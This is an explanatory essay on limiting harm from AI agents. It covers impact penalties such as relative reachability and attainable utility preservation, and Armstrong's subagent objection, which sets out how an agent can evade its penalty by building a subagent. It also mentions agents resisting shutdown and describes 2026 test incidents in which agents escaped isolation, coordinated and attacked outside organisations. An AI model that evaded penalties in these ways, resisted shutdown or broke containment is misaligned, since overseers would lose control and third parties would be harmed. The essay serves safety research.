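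A company whose agent is emailing 300 customers can limit how many people react to a mistake by sending ten emails, waiting a day, and then sending the rest. If one of the first ten customers points out a wrong account number that day, the mistake reaches ten people instead of 300. This doesn't put a firm limit on the harm, because one recipient might publish a confidential email, and some mistakes take longer than a day to notice.

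### Penalising impact itself

Caps on credits and emails limit the number of actions an agent can take. Researchers have also tried to measure how much an agent changes the world and to penalise large changes. Most early work, from about 2016 to 2020, used gridworlds, small simulated worlds in which a simple agent moves between squares.

Two of the best-known measures are relative reachability, from Krakovna and colleagues, and attainable utility preservation, from Turner and colleagues. Relative reachability penalises an agent for making states of the world harder to reach. If s is the current state, b is a baseline state for comparison, and R(s, x) is a number from 0 to 1 for how easily the agent can get from s to x, the penalty is

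(1/N) Σ max(R(b, x) − R(s, x), 0)

summed over all N possible states x. Suppose there are just four states, and deleting the old database makes two of them impossible to reach. If both were fully reachable before and the other two are unaffected, the penalty is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5.

Attainable utility preservation uses goals instead of states. The designers choose several auxiliary goals, which the agent isn't trying to achieve, and measure how each action changes its ability to achieve them. Leaving out a scaling factor, the agent maximises

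reward(s, a) − λ Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent could do on goal i after action a, ∅ means doing nothing, and λ sets the penalty's strength. As *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) explains, the idea is that an action that greatly affects many auxiliary goals probably also greatly affects what people really want.

This measure penalises gains in ability as well as losses. If B copies an administrator's password and its ability on one goal rises from 0.2 to 0.9, the penalty is 0.7λ, even though B has destroyed nothing. Relative reachability wouldn't count that gain. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) uses shutdown to explain why gains matter. If an agent predicts that someone will switch it off unless it acts, resisting shutdown preserves its ability to pursue its goals, so a penalty only for losses would not discourage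 it from resisting.

The choice of baseline also affects the agent's incentives. The same paper considers an agent that earns a reward for saving a vase. If impact is measured against a world in which the agent never acted, the unbroken vase counts as an impact at every later step, so the agent might save the vase, collect the reward and then break it. The paper instead uses a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step. The agent is then penalized only once for each change, and doing nothing incurs no penalty.

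These measures don't transfer easily to the billing migration. According to *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025), they apply only to fairly simple environments such as gridworlds, because they depend on observing the state of the world, and advanced agents work in environments that nobody can observe completely. The company can't list all the states that 300 customers might be in after reading an email, let alone calculate which of those states B could still reach.

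*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* extends attainable utility preservation by allowing any scoring function in place of the Q-values and by adjusting λ while the system runs, which gives a formal guarantee on the rate of violations. This removes some of the obstacles to using the idea outside gridworlds. But the guarantee doesn't limit how severe each violation is, and its usefulness depends on the quality of the score. If an email to 300 people is scored as a minor action, a low violation rate does little to protect them.

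### Armstrong's subagent objection

Attainable utility preservation measures what one particular agent could do. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Stuart Armstrong shows how an agent could avoid the penalty by building another agent. A robot on a grid earns a reward by reaching a blue button. Its penalty depends on how each action changes its ability to reach a red button, compared with doing nothing at that step. The robot can do the following:

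1. It builds a second robot without legs.
2. It programs the second robot to do nothing for two turns and then to act freely in the first robot's interest.
3. It gives the second robot legs and switches it on.
4. It does nothing from then on.

None of these steps changes the first robot's own route to the red button, so its penalty stays at zero. After step 4, that penalty is zero by definition, and the second robot can do whatever its builder wanted.

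Calculating the penalty over several future turns doesn't necessarily help, because the calculation requires an assumption about how the first robot will behave. The second robot's program can preserve the first robot's abilities while the first robot behaves as assumed, and ignore them as soon as the first robot does something else.

Comparing the world with one in which the agent never acted works better, particularly if the penalty counts losses of ability.

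| What the penalty counts | Compared with doing nothing at this step | Compared with never having acted |
|---|---|---|
| Gains in the agent's ability | A subagent can avoid it | A subagent can mostly avoid it |
| Losses in the agent's ability | A subagent can avoid it | The penalty still works |

With this baseline, the second robot can walk past the red button without the penalty the first would incur, but only if the first robot can't give it orders. If the second robot would obey a command to press the button, the first robot's ability to reach the button has increased, and the penalty includes that increase. The first robot therefore has to give up some control over the second to avoid the penalty. In the basic example, the second robot also can't press the red button on its way without causing a penalty.

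One reply is to measure facts about the world instead of the agent's abilities. *Low impact agency* (2023) points out that such a measure treats a change the same way whether the agent or its subagent caused it. For example, the number of records in the old database falls no matter who deletes them. But someone must choose the facts in advance, and the measure would not penalise a deletion from a table that nobody thought to count.

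A second proposal keeps a measure of ability but applies it to the agent's own main goal. Since a penalty can only subtract from the reward, the agent can never do better on the penalised goal than on the unpenalised one:

V_R(s) ≥ V_{R − penalty}(s) for every state s

The penalty is meant to stop the agent from gaining power for its real purpose without a change in its measured ability. Critics replied that this gives up much of the original benefit, because an agent can break a vase without becoming better or worse at its own task, and the penalty wouldn't prevent this. The proposal had also had very little testing at the time.

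Armstrong objects that counting a subagent's abilities as the agent's own requires a definition of a subagent. The first robot could set a boulder rolling towards the blue button, but a boulder can't choose its path, so it makes little sense to ask what it could achieve by choosing another. Subagents are easier to identify when an agent starts a child through a tool call, because the harness has a record of the parent and can count the child's actions towards a limit for the whole tree. It may have no record of a script that B schedules to run next week, or of a person whom C's email persuades to do something.

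*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) gives a more hopeful view of penalties that preserve an agent's flexibility. When resources are limited and the future is uncertain, these penalties should encourage an agent to build only subagents that it can easily stop or redirect. This fits Armstrong's finding that an agent avoiding a loss of ability benefits from keeping control of its subagent. However, this is an expectation about idealised agents, not a result from language-model agents.

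Armstrong regards subagents as one example of a wider problem. An agent can also lower its penalty by restricting its own future actions. If the robot disables its ability to turn, it can walk straight past the red button without ever being able to reach it.

These examples assume an agent that maximises a penalised reward very precisely. The limits on C, by contrast, are permissions and budgets in ordinary code. Even so, Armstrong's objection is another reason to count a child's effects against its parent's budget.

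### Incidents during tests in 2026

The best-documented recent failures happened while companies and a government institute were testing agents. Testers may remove protections that ordinary users have, so the figures don't measure how often agents cause such harm in normal use. But two of the cases affected real organisations outside the tests.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR investigated the breach and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack. Isolation failed both between the agents and between the test and the outside world. Lee and Lee cite the messages as a practical case of agents relaying information despite access controls. METR's counts don't show how many of the agents, if any, were subagents of others,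 so they are not direct evidence about join points or permissions that narrow from parent to child.

Lee and Lee, citing the incident report, write that the evaluation also ran without the classifiers, system prompts or automated review used in production. They add that the production harness and system prompt can reduce the measured tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. A reduction that large would make attacks much rarer, but it wouldn't limit how many could occur. If half of all runs led to an attack and these protections cut that to 0.5%, 1,200 runs would still produce six attacks on average.

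The incident report also concludes that agents can combine weaknesses whose danger isn't obvious when people assess them separately. Muruaga addresses a partly similar problem with forbidden pairs, but these apply only to actions that pass through the gateway. The agents in this case also got past the controls themselves, and a list of forbidden pairs is little use once an agent can bypass the gateway that enforces it.

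Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had reached the systems of three organisations during evaluations whose isolation was misconfigured. Correct settings may well have prevented the harm, but the outcome alone doesn't show whether the models would have found another way out, or whether narrower permissions or a reviewer would have stopped them. Anthropic later found that the models' behaviour was misaligned, which also suggests that the configuration was not the only cause.

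The UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs with internet access on and safety classifiers off, so the runs had neither network isolation nor automated review. That is 8.2% of runs, with a 95% interval of roughly 4.5% to 14% under the same Wilson formula used for auto mode's miss rate. The counts don't show whether the classifiers would have blocked any of the 19 actions, or how many had reversible effects. Stopping each of the 10 affected runs at its first unsanctioned action could have prevented up to nine of the 19.
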